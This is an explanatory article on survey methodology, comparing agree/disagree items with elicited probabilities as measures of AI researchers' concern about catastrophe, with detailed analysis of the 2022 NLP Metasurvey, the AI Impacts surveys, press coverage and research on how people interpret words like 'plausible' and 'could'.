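# Agreement questions and probability questions as measures of researchers' concern about AI catastrophe

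## Two ways of asking researchers about catastrophe

Since 2016, several research teams have surveyed AI researchers about the chance that AI will lead to a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a nuclear war or of human extinction. They have measured concern mainly with two kinds of question. In one, the respondent reads a statement about catastrophe and agrees or disagrees with it. In the other, the respondent gives the catastrophe a probability. The published results can look hard to reconcile:

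- Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, found that 36% of researchers in natural language processing (NLP) thought an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible this century.
- Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that the median machine-learning author in 2023 gave a 5% chance to AI causing human extinction or something similar.
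- Between 38% and 51% of those same authors gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad.
- O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found that 3% of AI researchers named existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, as their greatest worry.

These figures conflict if they are read as the share of AI researchers who are worried about catastrophe. They suggest a third of the field, perhaps half, or hardly anyone. The 36%, the 38% to 51% and the 3% are shares of researchers, but the 5% is the median of the probabilities that researchers gave.

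### Agreement items and elicited probabilities

An **agreement item** is a survey statement that respondents rate on a scale from agree to disagree. The 36% comes from one such item in the NLP Metasurvey, which Michael and colleagues ran in May and June 2022 among people who publish on how computers process human language.

An **elicited probability** is a number from 0% to 100% that a respondent gives for how likely an event is. Grace and colleagues collected such numbers in the AI Impacts survey, named after the research group behind it. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, they surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning venues.

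Both kinds of answer are evidence about a person's **credence**, which is how likely they think something is. A researcher can consider an AI catastrophe a remote possibility for years without putting a number on it. If a survey then requires a number, the one they give may fit their credence well or badly. Agreement with a statement depends both on credence and on how the respondent interprets the statement, and "plausible" can mean different things to different people.

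The teams chose their formats for different purposes. Michael and colleagues wanted to know how common the competing views on disputed issues were in their own field. They modeled their survey on the PhilPapers Surveys, in which David Bourget and David Chalmers polled philosophers on their field's long-standing controversies. Counting how many respondents agree with a statement is the natural way to measure how common a view is.

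Grace and colleagues wanted forecasts. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the series, argues that policy decisions already depend on guesses about the future, and that the rough guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guess of whoever is deciding. Grace does not claim that the numbers are reliable forecasts, and advises treating them as rough estimates.

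O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe. They argue that it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that it masks the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science. They have a point about uncertainty, because a 5% from someone who has studied the matter for years looks the same as a 5% from someone who made it up on the spot. Their objection is weaker on diversity. A set of elicited probabilities distinguishes people who answered 1%, 10% and 60%, while an agreement item may well put all three on the same side. Most of that diversity is lost later, when someone reduces the answers to a single figure. But O'Donovan and colleagues also have in mind diversity in what researchers worry about, which a question about the probability of one event cannot capture. Their own 3% comes from a third format, in which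 they asked respondents to write down the one thing about AI that most worried them and then sorted the replies by topic.

### Median, mean and the share above a cut-off

Suppose five researchers estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 80%. There are three common ways to summarise their answers.

The **median** is the middle answer when the five are put in order (0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 80%), which is 5%. The **mean** is the sum of the answers divided by their number, which is 96/5, or 19.2%. The third summary is the share of respondents whose answers are at or above a **cut-off**, the lowest probability that an analyst counts as concerned. With a cut-off of 10%, two of the five respondents are concerned, or 40%.

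| Summary | Result | Picture it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | The typical researcher sees a small risk |
| Mean | 19.2% | The group puts the risk at almost one in five |
| Share giving at least 10% | 40% | A large minority is concerned |

The mean, the median and the share of researchers who answer at least 10% are all correct summaries, and a writer can make the same five people sound relaxed or alarmed by choosing one of them. They are also sensitive to different changes in the answers. If the most worried researcher lowers their answer from 80% to 20%, the mean falls from 19.2% to 7.2%, while the median and the share stay the same. If the researcher at 10% says 9% instead, the share halves from 40% to 20%, while the mean barely changes and the median stays the same.

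The same gap between mean and median appears in real answers. On one of the AI Impacts questions about extinction, which 1,321 researchers answered in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A mean so far above the median indicates that most answers were low and a minority very high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to an adapted version of that question from the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, their median answer was in the range from 40% to 60% and their mean was 50.5%. It therefore makes little difference which figure a journalist quotes for that self-selected and much more worried audience, whereas the researchers' mean is about three times their median.

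Even the median can be reported with different emphasis. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* restated the 5% median by reporting that half of respondents gave 5% or more. It could also have reported that half gave 5% or less. Both are fair restatements. In the five-person example, each group is a majority of three, because the researcher who answered exactly 5% belongs to both.

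The median describes a typical respondent. The mean suits someone who wants to pool the group's answers into one forecast, since it reflects the size of every answer, though a few extreme answers can shift it a lot. Neither shows how many researchers are concerned. Counting them requires choosing a minimum probability that qualifies as concern.

### Who draws the line

A **camp** is a group of respondents counted together as concerned or unconcerned under a stated rule. With an agreement item, respondents sort themselves into camps. Michael and colleagues designed their scale to make them do so. It offered four answers (agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree and disagree) and no neutral option, because they wanted to push people to consider where they stood. Someone who leaned only slightly was meant to pick one of the two weak answers.

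With a probability question the respondent only supplies a number. The analyst does the sorting afterwards, by choosing a cut-off.

If the five researchers are asked whether they agree that an AI catastrophe is plausible, the one at 0% disagrees and the one at 80% agrees. The researcher at 1% might also agree, because a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster is enough to call it plausible. The researchers at 5% and 10% might disagree, because they use the word only for things that have a serious prospect of happening. In that case, two of the five agree, so 40% count as concerned. The 10% cut-off also produced 40%, but it counted the researcher at 10% instead of the one at 1%. Someone who saw only the two totals would miss this difference and conclude that the methods agreed.

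In Grace and colleagues' report, the number of respondents who count as concerned depends on the cut-off the analyst chooses. Grace and colleagues asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They reported that 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, which they described as considering such outcomes a nontrivial possibility. Only 38% gave at least 10%. About a fifth of respondents therefore count as concerned at the 5% cut-off but not at the 10% one, though their answers are the same. These respondents did not say whether they considered 5% a lot.

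Each method loses information that the other keeps. A reader who distrusts a 10% cut-off can recount the elicited probabilities at 1% or 25%, but can't do the same with answers to an agreement question. Ranges allow some recounting. The Harvard audience picked a range instead of typing a number, so an analyst can draw the line at 40% or 60% but not at 50%. But a person who agrees that a catastrophe is plausible has judged the risk in words. A probability doesn't include that judgement, so whoever sets a cut-off at 10% is supplying one that the respondents never gave.

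Even when researchers sort themselves by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, an analyst still has to write the statement and decide what agreement means. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Those answers are consistent, since a person can think a risk deserves attention and also think that other people exaggerate it. But an analyst would count these respondents as concerned if the survey used only the first statement, and as sceptics if it used only the second.

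### Why people care how big the camps are

Few readers can judge the arguments about AI catastrophe for themselves, so they look at how many experts hold a view to decide whether it is fringe, common or dominant. In September 2026, a leading researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that questions about "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, were rising after Anthropic's warning. A reader who wondered whether the researcher was an outlier could conclude that the view was common from the 38% to 51% of researchers who gave at least 10% in 2023, or that it was fringe from the 3% figure.

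How much the number of worried researchers can show depends on the claim. Grace makes the modest claim that some people who work in AI are worried about existential risk, and a third of the respondents is more than enough to support it. Grace writes that people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI is worried, which would be a strong reason for the public to feel reassured if it were true.

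Claiming that a view dominates the field requires much more support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites the 38% who gave a probability of at least 10% among its evidence for a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI are a significant threat. It also cites other evidence, including a 2023 statement on extinction risk with hundreds of prominent signatories. But the other 62% gave lower probabilities. The 38% figure can support a consensus only if many of those lower answers also count as seeing a significant threat, and the proposal does not defend that choice of cut-off.

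People who think the fear is overblown rely just as heavily on the number of researchers in each camp. A member of O'Donovan's team wrote RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. A question about a person's single greatest worry can't establish that conclusion, since a researcher may worry a good deal about extinction and still worry more about something else.

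In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle took this as a sign that unease about the pace of development had spread beyond "a small group of safety campaigners". The result is direct evidence of concern about the pace of development but weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe, because a researcher can want a slower pace for the sake of jobs or elections.

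Researchers also need to know how many of their colleagues hold each view. If they misjudge this, a young researcher may avoid an important topic because they believe reviewers will not value it, or an author may spend pages defending a position that most colleagues already hold. Michael and colleagues describe these problems as their reason for asking respondents to predict what share of the field would agree with each statement. The predictions were sometimes far off. On average, respondents expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, but 17% did.

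## The 2022 NLP Metasurvey statement on nuclear-scale catastrophe

In the NLP Metasurvey, Michael and colleagues asked researchers to agree or disagree with 32 statements that NLP researchers often discussed and publicly disagreed about. The statement about catastrophe was the last of four in a section on major risks and artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most of what a human mind can do, but Michael and colleagues deliberately left the term undefined and told respondents to use the definition they preferred. In February and March 2022, they tested the wording on about 26 people and asked whether any of it seemed leading.

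### Who answered, and how

The survey targeted people who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society. Michael and colleagues counted 6,323 such people. In May and June 2022, 480 people completed the survey, and 327 of them belonged to the target group. All the published percentages are based on those 327, about 5% of the target group.

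Michael and colleagues advertised the survey on Twitter, emailed the ACL's members, handed out flyers and stickers at its 2022 conference in Dublin and wrote personally to 568 prolific authors. The respondents were unrepresentative of the field. US residents made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while residents of the Asia-Pacific region made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Michael and colleagues chose not to reweight the answers, partly because the few Asian researchers who responded were probably not typical either. A result of 36% from a random sample of 327 people would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. This sample was not random, so the true uncertainty is larger, and there is no good way to calculate it.

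Respondents could choose one of four answers from "agree" to "disagree", or opt out by saying that they knew too little about the issue, that the question was ill-posed, or that they preferred not to answer.

Respondents made their predictions about the target group at the end of each section, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. Michael and colleagues told them the whole survey would take about 20 minutes. For 32 statements, 32 predictions and about a page of personal questions, that estimate allows less than 20 seconds per answer.

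### The wording, clause by clause

Respondents judged whether it was "plausible" that, at some point "this century", "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could cause a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Almost every part of the statement has more than one reasonable reading.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that "plausible" can mean anything from possible to likely, which makes a great difference to what the 36% believe.

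The phrase "decisions made by AI" narrows the statement. Taken literally, it excludes a terrorist who uses a chatbot to help design a weapon, because a person makes the decision. It includes an automated defence system that misreads a radar signal and orders a strike. Some respondents rejected the phrase, commenting that AI systems shouldn't be discussed as if they had agency, since every "decision" goes back to human choices about training data, design, testing and deployment. A researcher who held this view could disagree with the statement, or opt out of it as ill-posed, and still worry a good deal about what people will do with AI.

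"Could cause" softens the claim a second time. Respondents could agree if they thought only that AI plausibly *could* cause a catastrophe, not that it plausibly *will*. The phrase also leaves open how large AI's role must be. Some respondents thought that if tensions between countries were already high, a mistake by an AI system supplying one minor warning signal might be enough. People would still start the war in that scenario, with the AI system contributing bad information.

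The time limit, "this century", covered about 78 years, so someone who expected disaster in the 2030s and someone who expected it in the 2090s could both agree. Someone who thought dangerous AI was more than a century away would disagree, however dangerous they expected it to be.

The comparison with nuclear war sets a minimum size for the catastrophe but no maximum or number of deaths. Human extinction would qualify, and so would a disaster that most people survived. The statement does not require a nuclear war, so an AI-caused pandemic that did as much damage would also count. Some respondents seem to have assumed that it did require one, and called the idea ridiculous because nobody would ever hand an AI system the "big red button". Michael and colleagues suspect that all-out nuclear war is too far from what respondents normally think about for them to judge it well.

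### What respondents answered

Of the respondents who took a side, 36% chose "agree" or "weakly agree" and 64% disagreed. Michael and colleagues published the split between "agree" and "weakly agree" only as coloured bars without numbers, so readers can only estimate the share who chose "agree".

The survey's instructions steered people who were almost on the fence towards a weak answer, so the 36% who agreed that a catastrophe is plausible may include many who agreed only weakly. Michael and colleagues did not report how many, but they gave a breakdown for another statement, which predicted that funding and jobs in NLP would fall by at least half within ten years. On that one, 30% agreed but only 7% chose the full "agree", so about three quarters of those who agreed did so only weakly. Agreement that a catastrophe is plausible may be firmer than that, but the reported figure does not show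 that 36% of NLP researchers are convinced of the danger.

As a group, respondents correctly predicted that this was a minority view and roughly how large the minority was. Their guesses averaged 37%, counting each range as its midpoint. This average doesn't show that most individuals predicted well, since guesses that are too high and too low can cancel out.

Agreement was higher among the 81 women in the sample, at 46%, and among the 85 respondents who considered themselves members of an underrepresented minority in NLP, at 53%. The overall figure of 36% implies that about 33% of respondents other than women agreed, and about 30% of those outside the minority group. Michael and colleagues suggest that women and minorities are more pessimistic about society's ability to manage dangerous technology because technology has already harmed them disproportionately. This is a guess, as they did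 not ask respondents for their reasons. The overall figure also depends on who is in the sample. With equal numbers of men and women, and the same rates of agreement within each group, it would have been a few points higher.

### Counting the people who took no side

The 36% is a share of the respondents who took a side, because Michael and colleagues excluded opt-out answers from their percentages. They report that the opt-out rate was below 20% for every statement and below 10% for three quarters of them, but they don't give the rate for the catastrophe statement.

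If 10% of the 327 respondents opted out of the question, that would be 33 people, leaving 294 who took a side. If 36% of those 294 agreed, that would be 106 people, or 32% of all respondents. The table shows the percentages of all respondents who agreed and disagreed at different opt-out rates.

| Opted out | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 64% |
| 10% | 32% | 58% |
| 20% | 29% | 51% |

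Leaving out the people who opted out therefore raises the share who agreed with the statement by at most seven points and the share who disagreed by at most 13. If a fifth of respondents opted out, just over half of the sample disagreed with the statement.

Two other published results suggest that a fair number of people did opt out. Michael and colleagues report that 87% of respondents expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world in future, and that 32% of these optimists also found an AI catastrophe plausible. Multiplying the two gives 28% who held both views, but Michael and colleagues report 23%, and the gap is too large to come from rounding. The 23% is most likely a share of all 327 respondents, including those who opted out of either statement. If so, about one in six opted out of at least one of the two.

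Undecided respondents can be left out when the aim is to show how opinion divides among researchers who have one. But saying that 36% "of researchers" agree treats the undecided as if they had split in the same way as everyone else.

### The same researchers on other statements

The 327 respondents formed camps of very different sizes on other statements that also bear on the future of AI.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Predicted |
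|---|---|---|
| NLP research will have a good effect on the world | 87% | 71% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution this century | 73% | 57% |
| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 36% | 37% |

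The statement on automation has almost the same structure as the one on catastrophe. Both concern what is plausible this century, and both set a minimum scale by comparison with a famous event. Yet twice as many respondents agreed with the one on automation. The vagueness of "plausible" can't easily explain the gap, since both statements share it. Respondents seem to have distinguished between an AI upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and an AI disaster on the scale of a nuclear war.

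The 58% who wanted AGI to be a priority include people who are excited about it, because the statement mentions benefits as well as risks. The figure therefore doesn't show that a majority were concerned. Some respondents also expected great changes but didn't think AGI deserved attention, as 23% accepted the statement on automation and rejected the one on AGI.

Michael and colleagues also used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find sets of answers that tended to go together. In one set, which they labelled "Concern about Fast Progress", the most prominent views were that AGI is important and that recent work is moving towards it. The view that an AI catastrophe is plausible featured more strongly in another set, "Deep Learning Pessimism", alongside the views that most NLP research is scientifically dubious and that most work on explaining models is on the wrong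 track.

So some respondents may have agreed with the statement on catastrophe because they think AI systems are poorly understood and unreliable, rather than because they expect them to become extremely powerful. The evidence for this is thin, since each set accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers, and Michael and colleagues warn against using the sets to reason about individuals.

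### Does 36% understate concern?

Some respondents objected that all-out nuclear war was far too strong a comparison and said they would have agreed with something milder. Michael and colleagues infer that 36% underestimates the share of respondents who are "seriously concerned about negative impacts of AI systems".

Part of this inference is sound. A milder comparison should only increase the number of people who agree, because anyone who finds a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible ought to find a smaller one plausible too. Some of the respondents who dismissed the statement because of the "big red button" might also have agreed if they had taken nuclear war as a measure of size.

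But the inference also assumes that everyone who agreed was seriously concerned, which is doubtful for several reasons. Some of the 36% leaned only slightly towards agreeing. Others may have agreed because they could not rule a catastrophe out, or because of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Michael and colleagues considered checking for acquiescence by giving some respondents a reversed version of each statement, but decided that this would complicate the analysis too much. They also think it best to treat the answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior", because respondents may have been siding with or against a known ideological camp more than judging the statement itself.

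The comments about accidents raise a different problem, which is that 36% could well be too high as a measure of how many researchers fear AI taking over. A researcher who fears that a faulty warning system could lead to a mistaken weapons launch is concerned about a negative impact of AI, and so belongs in the total that Michael and colleagues have in mind. But the same researcher may think it absurd that an advanced AI system could escape human control. People who cite the 36% in debates about AI taking over wrongly count such a researcher among those who fear it.

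Commenting was optional, and Michael and colleagues do not report how many respondents made each kind of comment. The comments therefore show that people read the statement in different ways, but not which misreading was most common. It is reasonable to think that more than 36% of respondents were worried about some serious harm from AI, but there is no similar reason to treat 36% as the minimum share who were worried about any particular kind of catastrophe.

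### How the press retold it

Michael and colleagues gave each statement a short label for their charts and labelled this one "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe". Respondents saw only the full statement. The label omits the word "plausible" and the time limit, and "nuclear-level" is easier to mistake for "nuclear" than the full statement's comparison is.

Many readers learned of the survey through Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), an annual review of the field that summarised the results. The general press repeated the label when it covered the story that April. Bove (2023) put it in quotation marks in the headline, *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, and attributed the claim to a third of researchers. In the article, Bove describes the 36% as "warning" of such a catastrophe. Some of them had only chosen "weakly agree" for a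 statement about what was plausible, and the phrase quoted in the headline was not theirs. Bove also described them as researchers surveyed by Stanford, which had only reported the results.

Electronic Specifier's *36% of researchers fear nuclear-level AI catastrophe*, which passed on material from the company Atlas VPN, made the claim stronger. It opens by calling the respondents "credible AI experts" and reporting that over a third of them think AI "will cause" a catastrophe on that scale this century. Respondents could not have expressed that view, because the survey included no statement about what AI *will* do. The Jerusalem Post made a different mistake by discussing how AI might lead to a nuclear catastrophe, much as the respondents who wrote about the red button had done.

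Koberg (2023), in *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, also presented agreement with the statement as a prediction, and misquoted the statement by replacing "plausible" with "possible". But Koberg, unlike Bove, reported that more researchers had disagreed with the statement than agreed with it.

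## What agreeing that a catastrophe is plausible says about belief

Getting from "36% agreed" to "36% are concerned" takes three assumptions about how people answer an agreement item. Let p be a respondent's credence that AI will cause a catastrophe of the kind described. Let t be their **personal threshold**, the lowest credence at which they would agree with the statement. The assumptions are then:

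1. A respondent agrees if p is at least t, and otherwise disagrees.
2. t is about the same for everyone.
3. t is high enough that anyone who reaches it counts as concerned.

If all three hold, the 36% in the NLP Metasurvey is the share of respondents whose credence is above some common but unknown level. If thresholds can differ, the percentage alone doesn't show whether respondents disagree about the risk. Suppose every respondent gave the catastrophe a 5% chance, and 36% of them had a threshold of 5% or lower. They would all hold the same view of the risk and differ only in how they used the word "plausible". Or suppose everyone had a threshold of 10%, and 36% had a credence at least that high. The same result would then reflect a real division over the danger.

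### Belief as credence above a threshold

The assumption that people agree with a claim once their credence in it is high enough resembles what philosophers call the **Lockean thesis**, that belief is credence that meets a threshold. If the threshold is 90% or lower, someone who is 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny believes that it will be. Jackson, in *The relationship between belief and credence*, distinguishes a psychological version, that believing something just is having a high enough credence in it, from a version about rationality, that people ought to believe the things in which they rationally have a high credence. Jackson reserves the name for the version about rationality, but inferring credences from survey answers requires something closer to the psychological one.

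The best-known problem for the thesis involves a lottery. Suppose a fair lottery has 100 tickets and one winner, and the threshold for belief is 95%. Ticket 1 has a 99% chance of losing, so you should believe that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. If you put these beliefs together, you believe that all 100 tickets will lose, but you also know that one of them will win. Raising the threshold to 99.9% doesn't help, because the problem returns in a lottery with more tickets.

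In *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, Douven describes this as a conflict between the Lockean thesis and two principles that seem just as hard to deny. One is that if it is rational to believe each of two claims, it is rational to believe both together. The other is that it is not rational to believe a contradiction. Some philosophers keep the thesis and give up one of these principles. Others conclude that you shouldn't believe your ticket will lose, however many tickets there are, even though you should be almost certain that it will.

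If people think as this last group recommends, a researcher could be 98% confident that AI won't cause such a catastrophe without believing that it won't. The researcher might then hesitate to choose "disagree", much as someone with a lottery ticket keeps it until the draw.

Whether someone believes a claim may depend on the kind of evidence they have as well as on their credence. Jackson discusses a case from the philosopher Lara Buchak in which someone has stolen your phone, and only Jake and Barbara were in the room. If all you know is that men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones, your credence that Jake did it should be about 91%. Many philosophers think you still shouldn't believe it, because nothing points to Jake in particular. Two AI researchers could differ similarly. One might give a catastrophe a 5% chance because they can describe how an automated warning system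 might start a war, while the other gives it 5% only because new technologies sometimes go badly wrong. The researcher with the specific story may well be more willing to call the catastrophe plausible, since people often use that word for a story that makes sense.

Some philosophers also think that the threshold, t, depends on what is at stake. If you are 95% sure that your train leaves at nine, you may simply believe it when going to a picnic, but check the timetable when going to a job interview. Similarly, a researcher who would dismiss a 2% chance of a minor accident might refuse to dismiss a 2% chance of a nuclear-scale catastrophe. In that case, agreement partly reflects how bad the event would be, and t is lower for worse events. But stakes can also raise t, because a researcher who worries about frightening the public without good reason may want stronger evidence before endorsing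 an alarming statement.

The 36% who agreed did not necessarily think a catastrophe more likely than not. Philosophers usually put the threshold for belief somewhere between 50% and 100%, although Jackson cites a few who argue that it can be lower. But respondents were asked only whether a catastrophe is *plausible*, and a researcher who gives it a 5% chance can be quite certain that it is plausible. The value of t therefore depends mostly on what respondents take "plausible" and "could" to mean.

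### How people read "possible", "could" and "likely"

Psychologists have studied for decades how people use words of this sort. In the lecture *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, Teigen (2025) recalls describing to a class of students a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and a top prize of $1,000. Asked to complete the sentence "In this lottery, it is possible to win…" with a natural number, 80% of the students wrote $1,000. When "almost impossible" replaced "possible", they wrote $1,000 again. A single ticket has a 0.1% chance of winning the top prize, so the students used both "possible" and "almost impossible" to describe an outcome with that probability.

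People use "can" and "could" in a similar way. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, showed people how a product varied and asked them to write natural sentences about it using "will" or "can". When laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5, the top of the range, which few batteries reach. Yet in a further experiment, people took statements with "can" to describe something probable, so a listener may think an outcome is probable when the speaker meant a rare extreme.

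Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, found the same pattern in five experiments with projections of global warming, sea level rise and other climate-related outcomes. It held in Norwegian and English, and for "could", "may" and "possible" as well as "can". People used these words for the highest values in a range, however probable those values were, yet thought outcomes described this way had a substantial chance of happening.

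Speakers use "could" for extreme outcomes they consider improbable, and a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is at the extreme end of what AI might do this century. Respondents who read the NLP Metasurvey's statement as something they might say themselves could therefore agree with it even if they thought the catastrophe very unlikely, while those who read it as a listener would, as a claim that the catastrophe is a realistic prospect, would need a higher credence to agree. People who see in a headline that 36% agreed also read the statement as listeners, so they may overestimate how pessimistic many respondents were.

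Some people may not think about probability when they answer. When Teigen and colleagues asked people why activities such as mountain climbing were risky, the answers always mentioned how severe the harm would be, but fewer than 10–15% mentioned how probable or frequent it was. They preferred to say that "you can fall and be killed". A researcher who thinks about AI this way might agree that a catastrophe is plausible because they can picture one, without comparing p with any threshold.

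Words for probability can also point towards or away from an event, which can work against the threshold rule. Teigen told people about two forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Teigen then told another group that the price had reached $20, and two thirds of them judged the *first* forecaster more right, because "possible" points towards the event and "not quite certain" points away from it. "Plausible" also seems to point towards the event. A researcher who gives the catastrophe a 20% chance, but thinks the field hears too much about it, may disagree with the statement to avoid encouraging the idea.

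The most detailed evidence on how much readers differ comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) officially defines its likelihood words, so researchers can compare what people understand with what the IPCC intended. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community and showed them 13 sentences adapted from an IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers used a slider to show the probability they thought the report's authors had in mind, and gave the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the sentence.

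One group of volunteers received no guidance, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third group saw the official numerical range beside the word in every sentence, and a fourth saw a narrower range. The table shows the median best estimates.

| Term | Official meaning | No range in the sentence | Range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
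| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

The typical reader took "very unlikely" to mean a one-in-three chance when the sentence gave no range. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because double negatives may have confused some volunteers about what was unlikely. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained one, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". But double negatives can't explain why a quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as less than 70%.

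Each volunteer interpreted a given word similarly from one sentence to the next, but interpretations varied widely between volunteers. This variation was unrelated to age, sex or overall attitudes to climate change. The results suggest that a personal threshold is a fairly stable habit of language. They are some evidence that people have thresholds, and strong evidence that these thresholds differ from person to person.

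The problem also occurs outside Illinois and in languages other than English. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, and found that lay readers took the IPCC's probability terms to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

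Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, reported an online quiz of more than 5,000 people in which "realistic possibility" produced the widest spread of probability estimates of any phrase, although the British government officially defines it as a 40–50% chance. When people had to choose which of "could happen" and "might happen" conveyed the higher probability, they split almost evenly. Teigen's (2022) research review, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reports that people have translated "not certain" into anything from 5% to 70%, and that individuals differ more than most people seem to realise.

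These participants were mostly students or members of the public, and NLP researchers may use such words more uniformly. But many of Budescu's volunteers misinterpreted the words even with an official definition available, and Michael and colleagues gave respondents no definition of "plausible". Their respondents probably had quite different thresholds for calling a catastrophe plausible.

Putting a number in the statement, for example "plausible (at least a 5% chance)", would help only partly. In the Illinois experiment, adding numerical ranges to the sentences reduced the share of best estimates that fell outside the official meaning from 53% to 41%.

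### Two researchers who both answer 2%

Two researchers might both give a nuclear-scale AI catastrophe a 2% chance. One agrees that it is plausible, because 2% is not negligible and they wouldn't board a plane with that chance of crashing. The other disagrees, because they don't call something that unlikely plausible. Both are using the word in a normal way, but they give opposite answers to the survey when they would give identical answers to a probability question. If researchers' thresholds for "plausible" differ enough, someone who gives a 1% chance can agree while someone who gives a 10% chance disagrees, as in the earlier example of five researchers.

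The research on words also doesn't establish that the threshold is high enough to count as concern. Whether a 2% chance of catastrophe is worrying is a judgement about what risks are acceptable. If it is worrying, the researcher at 2% who disagreed also counts as concerned. If concern begins at 10%, neither of the two researchers counts as concerned, and nor does some unknown part of the 36%.

The "disagree" camp is even more mixed, because people can reject the statement for quite different reasons:

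| Respondent's view | Answer |
|---|---|
| AI could never cause anything like this | Disagree |
| There is a 2% chance, which is too unlikely to call plausible | Disagree |
| There is a 40% chance that AI causes a disaster that kills a million people, but nothing as bad as nuclear war | Disagree |
| There is a 2% chance, which is too high to dismiss | Agree |

The person who expects a disaster with a million deaths is arguably the most worried of the four, but an analyst who uses only this statement would count them as unconcerned. Disagreement can mean "impossible", "very unlikely" or "not that severe", and only the first implies there is nothing to worry about.

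This difficulty affects agreement items in general. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) illustrates it with the statement "I am generally a happy person". Someone might disagree because they are unhappy, because they are neither happy nor unhappy, or because they are happy only 55% of the time and don't count that as "generally". Someone who is always happy might also disagree, because "generally" is too weak. Similarly, a researcher who considered catastrophe almost certain could reject "plausible" as an understatement, though probably very few did.

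The strength of an answer is ambiguous too. Saris and colleagues point out that some people choose "strongly" to show that they are at the extreme of what the question asks about, and others to show that they are sure of their answer. Because the NLP Metasurvey's weak answers were meant for slight leanings, a researcher who was sure that a 2% chance counts as plausible could have chosen "agree", while one who put the chance at 30% but was unsure about the wording could have chosen "weakly agree". Even an exact count of weak answers wouldn't show how many respondents had low credences.

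### Acquiescence and the alternative of asking directly

Acquiescence is agreeing with a statement whatever it says, so a person who does it can agree however improbable they think the statement is. Saris and colleagues write that more than a hundred studies have shown that some respondents do this, and they describe three explanations, each with some evidence. One is that some people are agreeable by temperament and want to avoid friction. Another is that some assume the researchers running the survey believe the statements, and defer to them. The third is that people who want to finish quickly look for reasons why a statement might be true and stop when they find one.

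NLP researchers probably feel little deference when answering a survey by other NLP researchers, although a third of the respondents were PhD students. Respondents are more likely to have agreed out of haste, because the survey had so many questions. But only 17% agreed with the statement on scaling up existing techniques, so at most about 17% can have agreed with every statement.

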